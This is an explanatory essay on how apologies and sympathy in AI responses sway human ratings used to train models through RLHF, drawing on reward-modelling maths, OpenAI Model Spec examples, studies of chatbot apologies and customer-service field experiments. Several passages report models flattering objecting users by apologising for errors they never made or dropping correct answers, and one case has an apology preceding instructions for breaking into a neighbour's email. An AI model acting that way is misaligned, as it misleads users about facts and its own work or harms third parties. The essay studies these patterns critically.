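# How apologies and sympathy affect the ratings people give to AI responses

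## How ratings train AI models and where apologies come in

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rater is a person who scores or compares AI responses for training or evaluation. Training makes the kinds of answers that raters favour more common. Many of the responses they rate contain an apology or words of sympathy, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" or "I'm so sorry for your loss". If those words affect the ratings, they also affect what the model learns to write.

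### From one comparison to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual order of training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. This second stage works less well for qualities such as tone and politeness, where no single answer is correct, and people generally find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect people's choices between answers, and the training that uses them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

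The standard way to collect a choice is pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred GPT-4's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa, gave the information as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change.

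The reward data from this episode show only that the second response beat the first. It probably won because it had the right name, but its full sentence and careful advice also get some of the credit in training. An apology in a winning response would get some of the credit in the same way.

To turn many such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

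$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response is chosen half the time. The higher-scoring response is chosen 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Adding ten points to every score would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference.

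### The reward model and the training that follows

Raters cannot read every response a model produces during training, so developers build a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. They often start with a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model until the responses raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy and recommends judging it partly by how well it predicts comparisons held back from its training.

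In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If one feature is "contains an apology", it cancels out when both responses contain one, so the comparison provides no information about how to weight apologies. When only one response contains an apology, the rater's choice counts as evidence about the apology and every other difference between the two. If raters keep preferring apologetic responses for some other reason that the features capture poorly, the apology can get a positive weight that no rater meant to give it.

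Next the developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years the usual one was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake, the language model may drift far from where it began and exploit flaws in the reward model, so the developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give the ideal end point of this trade-off:

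$$\text{new probability of a response} \;\propto\; \text{old probability} \times e^{\,r/\tau}$$

Here τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. A small τ lets the scores pull harder.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization to train the language model directly on the comparisons. This method is derived from the same penalised objective and Bradley-Terry formula, so any preference raters have for apologies also influences the trained model.

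*From Approximation to Emergence* lists experts, AI feedback and task verifiers as sources of preference labels besides ordinary raters. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater, and it may be biased for or against apologies. A verifier that only checks whether a final number is right will give the same result with or without an apology. Comparisons also serve to rank finished models, so an apology could change a model's rank even when no training is involved.

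### Four places where apologies appear

"Chatbots apologize *a lot*," write Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) in *Chatbot apologies*, a philosophical paper that collects real examples. They do so on four kinds of occasion, and "I'm sorry" serves a different purpose in each.

A model might apologise when it refuses a request, for example by saying "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into your neighbour's email account." In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) gave "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a typical refusal by its older models. Starting with GPT-5, the company moved most such cases to what it calls safe completion, in which the model briefly explains why it cannot answer in full and then gives whatever help it safely can. An apology of this kind may now come at the start of a useful answer, so a rater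 has to judge the two together.

**Replies to a user's correction.** A chatbot may apologise when a user corrects a real mistake, such as the wrong closing time for a museum, but it may also apologise before any mistake has been established. In one exchange collected by Magnus and colleagues, a user began by complaining to Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood the frustration, and offered to look into the matter, before the user had said what the question was. The three philosophers observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not it is justified. A rater who favours the apologetic reply in such a case may be favouring an admission of an error that never happened.

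A model can apologise when it gives bad news that it did not cause, as in "I'm sorry to say that applications for that grant closed on Friday." An apology for the model's own failure to complete a task is similar. In a sample from the 2025 Model Spec, the model tries two approaches to a hard mathematics problem, apologises for being unable to solve it and offers to continue. OpenAI grades that reply as having minor issues, and a confident wrong solution as a violation.

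The Model Spec gives an approved and a rejected reply to a user who is still grieving for a father who died the year before. Both replies open by saying how sorry the model is about the loss, so a rater who gave credit for those words would have to give it to both. The approved reply then says that grief often lasts longer than people expect, and suggests a support group or a journal. The rejected reply tells the user that friends aren't therapists and that the choice is to dwell on it or move forward.

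The 2025 edition of the same document allows apologies "just once per context" and groups excess ones with needless hedging and disclaimers, which make an exchange less efficient and can strike users as condescending. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values. The new edition drops most of the style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

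### Kinds of apology

The first thing to establish about an apology is whether the speaker accepts blame. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and lists twelve components of an apology, illustrated by a café server who, distracted by a phone, spills coffee over a customer's book. The server makes a full apology by saying sorry, admitting to carelessness, acknowledging the damage, explaining about the phone, promising to put it away and offering to replace the book. Someone at the next table could also say "I'm sorry about your book" and mean it, but that would be a statement of sympathy, since the bystander admits to nothing.

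Apologies also differ in what they say about the error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked users whether they preferred rote, explanatory or empathic apologies. Their rote apology is a scripted formula, which in their test materials was just "I'm sorry" before the corrected answer. The table applies all five terms to one invented case, in which a chatbot gave a user the wrong departure time for a train.

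| Term | What it contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of sympathy | Regret for the trouble, no blame accepted | "I'm sorry you had such a bad morning." |
| Full apology | Regret and acceptance of responsibility | "I'm sorry. I gave you the wrong time, and that was my mistake." |
| Rote apology | The bare words | "I'm sorry. The train leaves at 8:40." |
| Explanatory apology | How the error came about | "I'm sorry. I read the weekend timetable. The train leaves at 8:40." |
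| Empathic apology | The effect on the other person | "I'm so sorry. Missing a train can spoil a whole day. The next one leaves at 8:40." |

The terms can overlap. An explanatory apology that owns the mistake is a full apology too, and a refusal can carry a rote one.

The apology effect is the change in a rating caused by adding an apology while everything else in the response stays the same. Explanatory apologies make this effect hard to measure because they also add information. "I read the weekend timetable" tells the user what went wrong and perhaps what to check next time. Harland and colleagues count informing the other party among the three functions of apology, along with giving emotional support and restoring the offender's standing. A rater who prefers the explanatory version may therefore be preferring a more informative answer. A rote apology is a better test because it adds almost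 nothing besides courtesy.

Magnus and colleagues, three philosophers, hold that a chatbot cannot apologise because it has no beliefs or intentions and cannot take part in the mutual recognition that repairs a relationship. In their view, even its most elaborate wording is at most a rote apology. They may be right, but ratings do not depend on it, because raters see only the words. Ashktorab and colleagues, a group that includes all three philosophers, also set the problem aside, and study words that would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely.

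### Two senses of sympathy

"Sympathy" can mean two things here, and they can affect a rating for different reasons. One is the sympathy that a response expresses towards the user, such as a condolence. A rater may value it as part of the answer, and is sometimes right to do so.

Raters may also feel sympathy towards whoever apologises. Between people, an apology can soften resentment and lead to forgiveness. Harland and colleagues note that studies of apologising machines rest on the "computers are social actors" paradigm, the idea that people unconsciously apply the same social scripts to technology as to each other. If raters do this, they may penalise a mistake less when the model admits it gracefully. They might even give higher ratings for qualities unrelated to the apology, such as clarity, which would be a halo effect.

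A response can express sympathy for the user without gaining the rater's sympathy for the AI, and vice versa. "I'm sorry, I got that wrong" expresses hardly any sympathy for the user but may make the rater feel some for the AI. A condolence is full of sympathy for the user but gives the rater no mistake to forgive. Someone running a rating programme might want ratings to reflect the sympathy a response shows the user, but not the rater's sympathy for the AI.

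### What training would do with the difference

Even a slight preference can matter a good deal once a model is trained on it. Suppose raters compare two copies of the same answer, one with a rote apology and one without, and choose the apologetic copy 55 times in 100. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the apology adds 0.2 points to the answer's score. That is too little to make up for a poor answer. Against another answer that scores a full point higher, the apology would raise the poor answer's share of the choices from 27% to 31%.

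Suppose the reward model learns this preference exactly, τ is 0.1, and the starting model apologises in 10% of the cases where it could. At the ideal end point of training, the odds of an apology rise about sevenfold, and the model apologises in 45% of those cases. If raters had instead chosen the apologetic copy only 45 times in 100, the share would fall to about 1.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and real training has no perfect reward model and doesn't reach the ideal end point, but they show how a preference too small to notice in any one comparison can change how often a model apologises.

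If an apology raises a rating without improving the answer, training will reward apologising, including to users who complain without cause. Training will discourage courtesy if an apology lowers the rating of a good answer, and the model may then be less courteous to a bereaved user as well as to one who wanted a train time. Both can happen in the same rating programme. The basic Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as having the same preferences, but Liu and colleagues point out that they differ in expertise, attention and values. Ratings from people who like apologies and people who find them tiresome could cancel out in the average, as could higher ratings for apologies after corrections and lower ratings for apologies in refusals.

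## Deciding when an apology should count

Raters who are asked only which response is better must each decide what "better" includes, so they may disagree about whether an apology should count. Suppose two responses give the same correct closing time for a museum, and one adds "I'm sorry about the mix-up." A higher rating for the apologetic response is accurate if the ratings are meant to predict which response users would prefer and users like apologies, but it is a mistake if the ratings are meant to show which response has the right closing time. The apology effect is a bias only when it moves ratings away from what they are meant to measure.

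There are two reasonable positions on whether an apology should count. The first, which I'll call the acknowledgement view, is that a good response includes admitting an error and recognising the trouble it caused the user. The second, the empty-words view, is that an apology should get no credit because a model gives up nothing by apologising and the apology gives the rater no information about the answer.

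### The case for counting an apology

If a model gives a user a second closing time for a museum without comment, the user can't tell whether the first was wrong or the museum's hours vary by day. Admitting the error makes this clear. Acknowledging the effect on the user can help too, because a response that mentions the user might miss a booked slot can go on to explain how to change the ticket. Users also have their own reasons for liking apologies, and a programme meant to serve them has some reason to take that into account.

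Professional norms support the same conclusion. Someone who gave a client the wrong date would normally apologise, and the client would notice if they didn't. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec includes care as one of its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. An apology after a real mistake fits that description fairly well.

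The revision also lets style adapt to people's preferences, which might suggest that apologies are a matter of taste. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that some of what OpenAI removed or cut back as style guidance, such as kindness and loving humanity, was never just style. If he is right, a programme can't dismiss warmth just by calling it style.

In two examples in the 2025 edition, OpenAI judges the same reply differently depending on the user's state. Both users write that television newscasters can read their thoughts, but the second adds that this is causing stress. OpenAI approves a calm, questioning reply to the first user, who shows no distress, and marks the same reply down for the second because it doesn't respond to the distress. The approved reply to the second user opens with "I'm sorry you're feeling stressed", but it also suggests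 talking to a clinician and gives a crisis number, so the sympathy is only part of the difference.

### The case against

Magnus and colleagues hold that a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one. They compare it to a bank's recorded apology for keeping a caller on hold, which could be replaced with music and make little difference. A person who apologises seriously commits to not repeating the wrong, and other people can hold them to it. Many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Even if a chatbot does better later, that doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to improve.

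Their argument about information matters most for ratings. People can pretend that a chatbot is giving testimony even if it believes nothing, much as they can use Orion's belt to find a star without believing that there is a hunter in the sky. If the chatbot is reliable, this pretence gives them knowledge of the world, whereas pretending that the chatbot is sorry gives them only a belief about an imaginary speaker.

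The three philosophers allow that a model's apologies would become informative if it apologised more for graver mistakes, did not apologise when it had made none, or credibly signalled that it would avoid similar errors. Part of the dispute is therefore an empirical question about how closely models' apologies follow their errors.

### What an apology reveals about the answer

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a user challenges an answer. They prepared 210 questions in seven fields, including health, law and history, divided equally among facts, explanations and requests for advice. After a model answered, a scripted user objected, for example with "That's completely false." The objections varied in strength and in their target, such as the truth of the claim, the evidence for it or the model's right to give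 advice. The researchers ran the resulting 2,310 scenarios on 14 models and collected 32,340 replies.

A language model labelled each reply for whether it apologised and whether it kept, softened, abandoned or replaced the original claim. About 33% of the replies apologised. Of those, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. If softened, abandoned and replaced claims all count as changed, then out of every 1,000 replies, about 194 apologised and kept the claim, 136 apologised and changed it, 456 kept it without apologising, and 214 changed it without apologising.

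| | Claim changed | Claim kept | Total |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Apology | 135 | 192 | 327 |
| No apology | 215 | 458 | 673 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

A rater who knew only that a user had objected should put the chance of a changed claim at 35%. Seeing an apology should raise it to 41% (135 out of 327), and seeing none should lower it to 32% (215 out of 673). The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of this evidence. It compares how common apologies are among changed claims with how common they are among kept ones:

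$$\frac{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{changed})}{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{kept})} = \frac{135/350}{192/650} \approx 1.3$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the apology provided no evidence. The ratio would have to be about 7.4 to raise the chance of a changed claim from 35% to 80%.

The average also conceals large differences between models. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their claims in more than 85% of their apologetic replies. When Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B apologised, they gave way more often than they kept their claims. A rater who doesn't know which model wrote a response can't tell which pattern applies. Newer models have overtaken the strongest ones in this set, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so a programme would need to repeat the count for the models it rates.

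Apologies followed the user's tone more clearly, appearing in 22.5% of replies to mild objections, 33.1% of replies to medium ones and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. The researchers tested all three strengths on the same first answers, so a stronger objection did not mean that the model had made a worse mistake. Magnus and colleagues would want nearly the opposite from an informative apology.

Even when a response changes a claim, the change may not be a correction. Two automated judges rated about 96% of the 980 first answers to factual questions correct, and a manual check of 50 answers agreed, so giving way to the user would nearly always have been a mistake. A rater who took an apology as a sign that the answer had improved would therefore be assuming, on weak grounds, both that the answer had been revised and that the revision was correct.

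These scripted objections followed right and wrong answers alike, but real users probably object more often when something is wrong, so an apology could be better evidence in a programme that uses real complaints.

The labels also add some uncertainty. Two human experts independently labelled 100 of the replies, and Alnasser and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.91 on whether a reply contained an apology but only 0.54 on what had happened to the claim. Much of their disagreement about the claims was over degree, since kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers grouped softened claims with kept ones and abandoned claims with replaced ones.

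The automated judge also had trouble telling changed claims from kept ones. If its errors were random, they would have made the difference between the two look smaller, and the true likelihood ratio would be somewhat above 1.3. The gap between the two kappas may matter more for a rating programme. Raters can almost always spot an apology, but even experts struggle to agree on how the reply changed the answer, if at all. A hurried rater may rely on the apology because it is easier to see.

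### What an apology reveals about later behaviour

Someone who holds the acknowledgement view might reply that an apology is a sign that the speaker will behave better. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with AI agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received none and the other player received 10. A player gets fewer penalty points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

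The experimenters told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's decision. Both then chose their next move. The experimenters recorded 8,640 such games with four models.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 often apologised after it had cooperated and the other player had exploited it. In 30 trials of that kind without earlier game history, both copies apologised and then defected.

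Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated more often when it apologised, while Mistral cooperated less often. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude cooperated in about 73% of games when it apologised and 41% when it didn't. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated in about 49% of games with an apology and 94% without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for a defection, but they apologised so consistently that there were almost no games without an apology for comparison.

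In economic models of apology, an apology is more believable when it requires a sacrifice. A further experiment drew on this idea by letting an apologising agent take on some of the other player's penalty points. After defecting alone, GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30 games and Gemini in 8 of 30, and both players cooperated afterwards in all of these games. Claude took on points in 14 games, and both players cooperated in only three of them, compared with nine of the 16 in which it apologised without taking on points. Mistral took on points in all 30 games, and mutual cooperation followed in one. The sacrifice was rather nominal, since the transferred points did not affect the payoffs of the next move and the game ended after that move.

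These figures don't show that apologies or payments caused anything, because the agents chose when to make them. Some of Claude's messages also described mutual defection as cooperation, so part of the mismatch may come from confusing the two options. A penalty game between two copies of a model is also very different from a conversation with a user. Still, apologies went with more cooperation in one model and less in another, so they are a poor basis for predicting how an unidentified model will behave.

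### Five cases

Suppose a response corrects an earlier mistake by saying "I'm sorry, the time I gave you was wrong. The museum closes at five." On both views, the correct time earns most of the credit. The statement that the earlier time was wrong can also earn credit, because the user now knows to discard that time. The views differ only over "I'm sorry", which earns a little credit on the acknowledgement view and none on the empty-words view.

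**An apology with no fix.** If the response apologises at length but gives no new time, the user still doesn't know when to arrive. Even on the acknowledgement view, this apology should earn little because it does nothing to put things right. On the empty-words view, it earns nothing and may do harm. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may take an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. Admitting that the model can't find the answer is more useful, because the user then knows to look elsewhere.

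In one recorded exchange, a model correctly says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and the user objects. The model tells the user that they are right, repeats 1989 and apologises for the error. Both views support a lower rating because the model has acknowledged an error it hadn't made and given the user false information about its first answer. Another model apologised in case there had been a misunderstanding and repeated that element 8 is oxygen. That apology admits no error, so a rater can reasonably decide not to lower the rating for it.

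A response might apologise before giving harmful content, for example by saying "I'm sorry, I know this is a sensitive subject" and then explaining how to get into a neighbour's email account. The instructions work just as well with the apology. On the acknowledgement view, the apology also goes to the wrong person, since the neighbour is the one who would suffer. Neither view gives a reason to rate the response as less harmful. Raters need to read past the opening, because so many refusals begin with "sorry" that someone skimming could mistake this response for one.

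**Condolence to a bereaved user.** On the acknowledgement view, a condolence is part of the answer. OpenAI's 2025 guidance on mental health conversations instructs the model to begin by acknowledging the user's feelings. It rejects a reply to a user thinking of suicide that opens with "I am not a therapist", even though the reply then gives a crisis line. But on a strict empty-words view, the condolence gets no credit because nobody is sorry.

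Applying the argument about empty apologies to condolences seems too strict, because that argument concerns words that purport to repair a wrong, and a condolence admits no wrong. A condolence can comfort someone without adding any information about the rest of the answer. A model can still mislead by claiming to grieve. When a user who felt sad asked how the model was, OpenAI rejected a reply in which the model claimed to feel down too, and also rejected a flat statement that it had no feelings. It approved a reply in which the model said it was sorry the user was feeling down and offered to talk.

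### A rule for each rating scale

An apology or expression of sympathy should generally count toward ratings of how a response treats the user, but not toward ratings of its content. If a bereaved user asks how to register a death, a condolence may improve the rating for tone, but it can't make up for giving the wrong deadline.

An AI's instructions can change what a rater should look for. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a company tells its customer-service bot to use empathetic language when explaining that it can't give a refund. A rater scoring how well the bot follows instructions should check for that language.

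Overall preference is harder to set a rule for, because raters make one choice that has to cover everything about the responses. If they use apologies to break ties, training can amplify even that slight preference. A programme that wants to measure quality should let raters record a tie, and have them choose a response for its apology only when the situation calls for one.

| Rating scale | May an apology move the rating? | How to apply the rule |
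| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual accuracy | Down only | Lower it if the apology admits an error that didn't happen |
| Helpfulness | Only through useful information | Credit a fix or a warning that an earlier answer was wrong, but give nothing for "sorry" |
| Honesty | Up or down | Credit a true admission of failure; mark down a false admission or a claim to feel grief |
| Following instructions | Only if the instructions cover it | Check whether the user or developer asked for apologetic or empathetic wording, or asked for none |
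| Harmlessness | No | Judge the content that comes with the apology |
| Concision | Down only | Mark down repeated or long apologies |
| Tone and support | Up or down | Credit an apology for a real mistake or a fitting condolence; mark down one that is out of place |
| Overall preference, as a prediction of users' choices | Yes | Count it as much as the intended users would |
| Overall preference, as a judgement of quality | Sometimes | Let it decide between equal answers only after a real mistake or in response to distress; otherwise record a tie |

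## What apologies do to customers' ratings and spending

Some of the best evidence on how much an apology can change a rating comes from companies that apologised to some customers and not to others. These customers had spent real money, and in two cases researchers tracked their purchases for about three months afterwards. The results were mixed. Nearly half of one seller's unhappy customers withdrew a bad rating after an apology. Uber passengers spent about the same whether or not the company apologised for a late ride. Customers of a food delivery service gave lower ratings and came back less often after an apology.

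### Bad ratings on eBay

In *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month on the German eBay site. Buyers could rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative. About 99% of eBay ratings were positive, and a seller whose share of positive ratings fell below 98% lost its official "PowerSeller" status, so the firm badly wanted to get rid of neutral and negative ratings. At the time, eBay stopped counting a rating if the buyer and seller agreed to withdraw it.

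Between November 2007 and April 2008, 632 customers left the firm a neutral or negative rating. Each received one of three emails, chosen at random: an apology with a request to withdraw the rating, an offer of €2.50 for withdrawing it, or an offer of €5. The larger offer was about a fifth of the average purchase, which was €23.20 with postage.

After the apology, 44.8% of customers withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. The difference between the last two rates could easily be chance. Customers who had paid more for their purchase were less likely to accept the money, but the price made no clear difference to how customers responded to the apology.

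The firm didn't send any group a plain request to withdraw their ratings, so the experiment compares apology with money and can't isolate the apology's effect. If 40% of customers would have agreed to a plain request, the apology added about five percentage points, and the offers of money discouraged many people from agreeing. If only 15% would have agreed, the apology added about 30 points and the money a few. The data are consistent with both possibilities. Abeler and colleagues doubt that payment destroyed any goodwill, since these customers had little to begin with, but customers could also have seen the offer as a bribe.

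The emails differed in other ways too. The sample apology repeated the customer's complaint about slow delivery and explained that the manufacturer had sent the wrong goods. The emails offering money gave no explanation and asked for bank details, so some customers may have responded to the explanation in the apology. The apology was also not a full one, because the firm avoided admitting guilt.

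Even so, many customers removed a bad rating in return for words, from a large firm with an obvious motive for sending them.

### Late rides on Uber

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, ran a far larger experiment that did include a group with no apology. It covered 1.5 million Uber riders in six of the company's largest markets in 2017. Riders entered the experiment after a trip that took much longer than the app had estimated. The cut-off varied by city to catch the latest 5% of trips, which were usually at least 10 to 15 minutes late.

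Each of the eight groups got one of four messages, with or without a $5 coupon. One message had no apology. A basic apology acknowledged that the trip had fallen short, a "status" apology added that this was Uber's fault, and a "commitment" apology said the company was working on more reliable arrival times. Uber sent the emails an hour after the trip and tracked each rider for 84 days.

Over the next seven days, riders in the control group spent an average of $45.42, while those who received an apology but no coupon spent $45.75. Based on Halperin and colleagues' standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for this 33-cent difference runs from about 3 cents less than the control group to 68 cents more.

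The three apologies changed spending by an estimated −0.2% to +0.7% after a week, in regressions that adjust for each rider's history, the city and the time. None of these estimates is distinguishable from zero. A coupon with no apology raised spending by about 1.5%, even after subtracting the discount.

By day 84, the estimates for apologies without a coupon had drifted down to between −0.6% and −1.4%. Halperin and colleagues call the pooled effect at that point significantly negative, although none of the three messages had a significant effect on its own in the spending regressions. The evidence is stronger for the fall between day 7 and day 84 (p < 0.001).

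Some riders received a second apology after a second late trip, and some received a third after a third late trip, while comparable riders got no further message. Repeated apologies in words alone made no measurable difference. With a coupon, the first apology raised spending by about 2% over the following week, and the second had no significant further effect. Riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. The abstract of the 2022 journal version of *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* also warns about apologies that promise to do better.

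These results are a weak test of the words themselves, because riders opened only about 30% of the emails. If the apology affected only the riders who opened it, its effect on them would be roughly three times the average. Even for the most favourable estimate, that is still small, at a little over 2% in the first week. The wording was also rather corporate. The subject lines and main paragraphs never use "sorry" or "apologise", and the basic email says only that "we know that's not ok". Riders might have reacted differently to a warmer message.

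Halperin and colleagues compare their results with a separate experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, where an apology without a coupon also had no significant effect on spending. The result at Uber therefore doesn't seem to depend on Uber's reputation at the time.

### Why a free apology should fail

The Uber experiment tested a model of apologies that Ho, one of its designers, had published in 2012. In the model, an apology matters only as a signal, meaning something a customer can use to work out what kind of firm they are dealing with. There are good firms and bad firms. Bad firms run late more often, but traffic or weather can delay either kind, and the customer sees only the late ride. Events then go as follows:

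1. The customer has some belief about how likely the firm is to be good, and the late ride lowers it.
2. The firm, which knows its own type, decides whether to apologise. Apologising may cost it something.
3. The customer revises the belief after seeing an apology or silence.
4. The customer compares the firm with an alternative, such as a rival app or the bus, and stays if the firm looks more likely to be good.

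Bayes' rule gives the revised belief in step 3. Let p be the customer's belief after the late ride, and let q<sub>G</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> be the chances that a good firm and a bad firm would apologise:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{apology}) = \frac{p\,q_G}{p\,q_G + (1-p)\,q_B}$$

Suppose p is 60%. If good firms apologise 80% of the time and bad firms 40%, an apology raises the belief to 75%. If both always apologise, the belief stays at 60%, however well they write. The effect depends on the ratio between good and bad firms' chances of apologising, the same kind of likelihood ratio that was only about 1.3 for AI apologies and changed answers.

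Cost can keep the two chances apart. A firm apologises when the profit from keeping the customer, multiplied by the increase in the chance that the customer stays, exceeds the cost of apologising:

$$\pi \times [F(b_1) - F(b_0)] > \kappa$$

Here π is the profit, κ is the cost, and b₁ and b₀ are the customer's beliefs after an apology and after silence. F(b) is the chance that a customer with belief b stays, which equals the share of possible alternatives that would look worse than the firm.

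In an invented example, an apology decides whether a customer stays. A good firm expects to earn $8 from the customer in future, while a bad firm expects only $3 because the customer will soon find out that it is bad. If apologising means giving away a $5 coupon, only the good firm gains by doing it, so the customer can tell the two apart. If apologising is free, both firms gain by doing it, so both apologise and the customer learns nothing about which kind of firm it is.

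In the model, repeated apologies should become less effective for two reasons. The first is that customers learn about the firm from each ride, so after enough rides they have little doubt left to resolve. The apology that raised a customer's belief that the firm is good from 60% to 75% would raise it only to 97% for a customer who is already 95% sure.

An apology may also imply a promise. In an extension of the model, the customer in effect offers to stay if the firm apologises, but to leave at once if it is late again. Good firms can accept those terms because they expect to be on time. If a firm apologises and is then late again, the customer holds the broken promise against it as well as the late ride, so it may end up worse off than if it had not apologised.

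The Uber results partly fit this. Apologies without a coupon had little effect, and coupons had more. But a coupon alone worked about as well as a coupon with an apology, so riders may just have liked the discount. To check, Halperin and colleagues used another experiment, in which Uber had sent $5 codes at random times. Net spending was about 8% lower with those codes than with coupons sent after a late ride. The comparison is slightly uneven because riders could use the random code several times in a week, and net spending subtracts every discount.

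The results for repeated apologies fit the model less well. The model suggests that repeating apologies that cost the firm little should backfire, but the third apology lowered spending when it came with a coupon and had no measurable effect without one. A broken promise could explain the drop, though it isn't obvious from the model why only the riders with coupons reacted. The model also implies that apologies should work best on new customers, who know least about the firm. For apologies in words alone, however, the estimated effect was smallest among the newest riders, though the estimates were imprecise.

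A chatbot loses nothing by apologizing, so a rater who reasoned like the customer in this model would mostly ignore the apology. Many of the eBay customers didn't ignore the seller's apology, even though they had just as much reason to.

### When an apology makes things worse

In *When social accounts backfire*, Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004) tested apologies that accompanied unfair treatment. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a way to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. Participants received a low offer with an apology, a polite message or no message. Compared with no message, the apology and the polite message each made people see the offer as more unfair, reject it more often and punish the other player more. Further analysis traced this reaction to a suspicion that the message was manipulative.

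That suspicion is understandable, because a player who was really sorry about a low offer could have made a higher one. The closest case in a rating programme is a response in which the AI apologises for a failure it could have fixed.

In another laboratory study, Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) found that people who had harmed someone were less likely to be punished if they apologised. But those who were punished despite apologising were punished just as severely as those who hadn't apologised. They conclude that people either fully accept an apology or reject it. If raters behave the same way, a small average effect of apologies could come from a few raters who forgive a mistake completely and many who don't forgive it at all.

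An apology can also do harm by drawing attention to a failure. Jenkins, Fombelle and Steffel (2019), in *When Apology Isn't the Best Policy*, tested this with 3,083 customers of a restaurant delivery service whose orders arrived up to 15 minutes late. The service apologised to some of them and said nothing to the others. Among the 440 who answered a survey, those who had received an apology gave ratings 0.21 to 0.29 standard deviations lower for satisfaction, trust and likelihood of recommending the service.

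Customers who received an apology were also less likely to order again. Over the next 90 days, 74.8% of them did (1,052 of 1,406), compared with 78.8% of customers who received no apology (1,322 of 1,677). Adding a $5 discount didn't significantly help, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *When Should You Apologize for a Service Failure?* (2022).

The researchers' explanation is that many customers hadn't thought of a slightly late dinner as a failure until the company called it one. In support of this, Northeastern University's *The customer might always be right, but apologies actually backfire* reports that customers who received a plain notice of the new delivery time were more satisfied than those who received an apology, so learning about the delay was not the whole problem. Apologies raised satisfaction when customers already knew about the failure or had complained. The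 five experiments appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, and CMM's *Are Apologies for a Service Failure Always the Best Policy?* (2026) also reports that apologies backfire when consumers are unaware of the failure.

Raters could react like the delivery customers. A rater who missed a model's wrong date earlier in a conversation will notice it when the model apologises. The rater may then score the apologetic response below one that gives the right date without mentioning the error, or below one that repeats the mistake.

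Apologising for a small mistake sometimes helps. Science Says, a digest of marketing research, summarises a 2024 paper by Laura De Kerpel and colleagues on apologies for trivial mistakes in marketing emails. The research included a field experiment with 20,640 customers of a footwear company, and the apologies led to more positive evaluations. The results may differ from those for late food deliveries because a slip in an advert doesn't inconvenience the reader. According to the digest, repeated apologies of this kind can also make a company look less competent.

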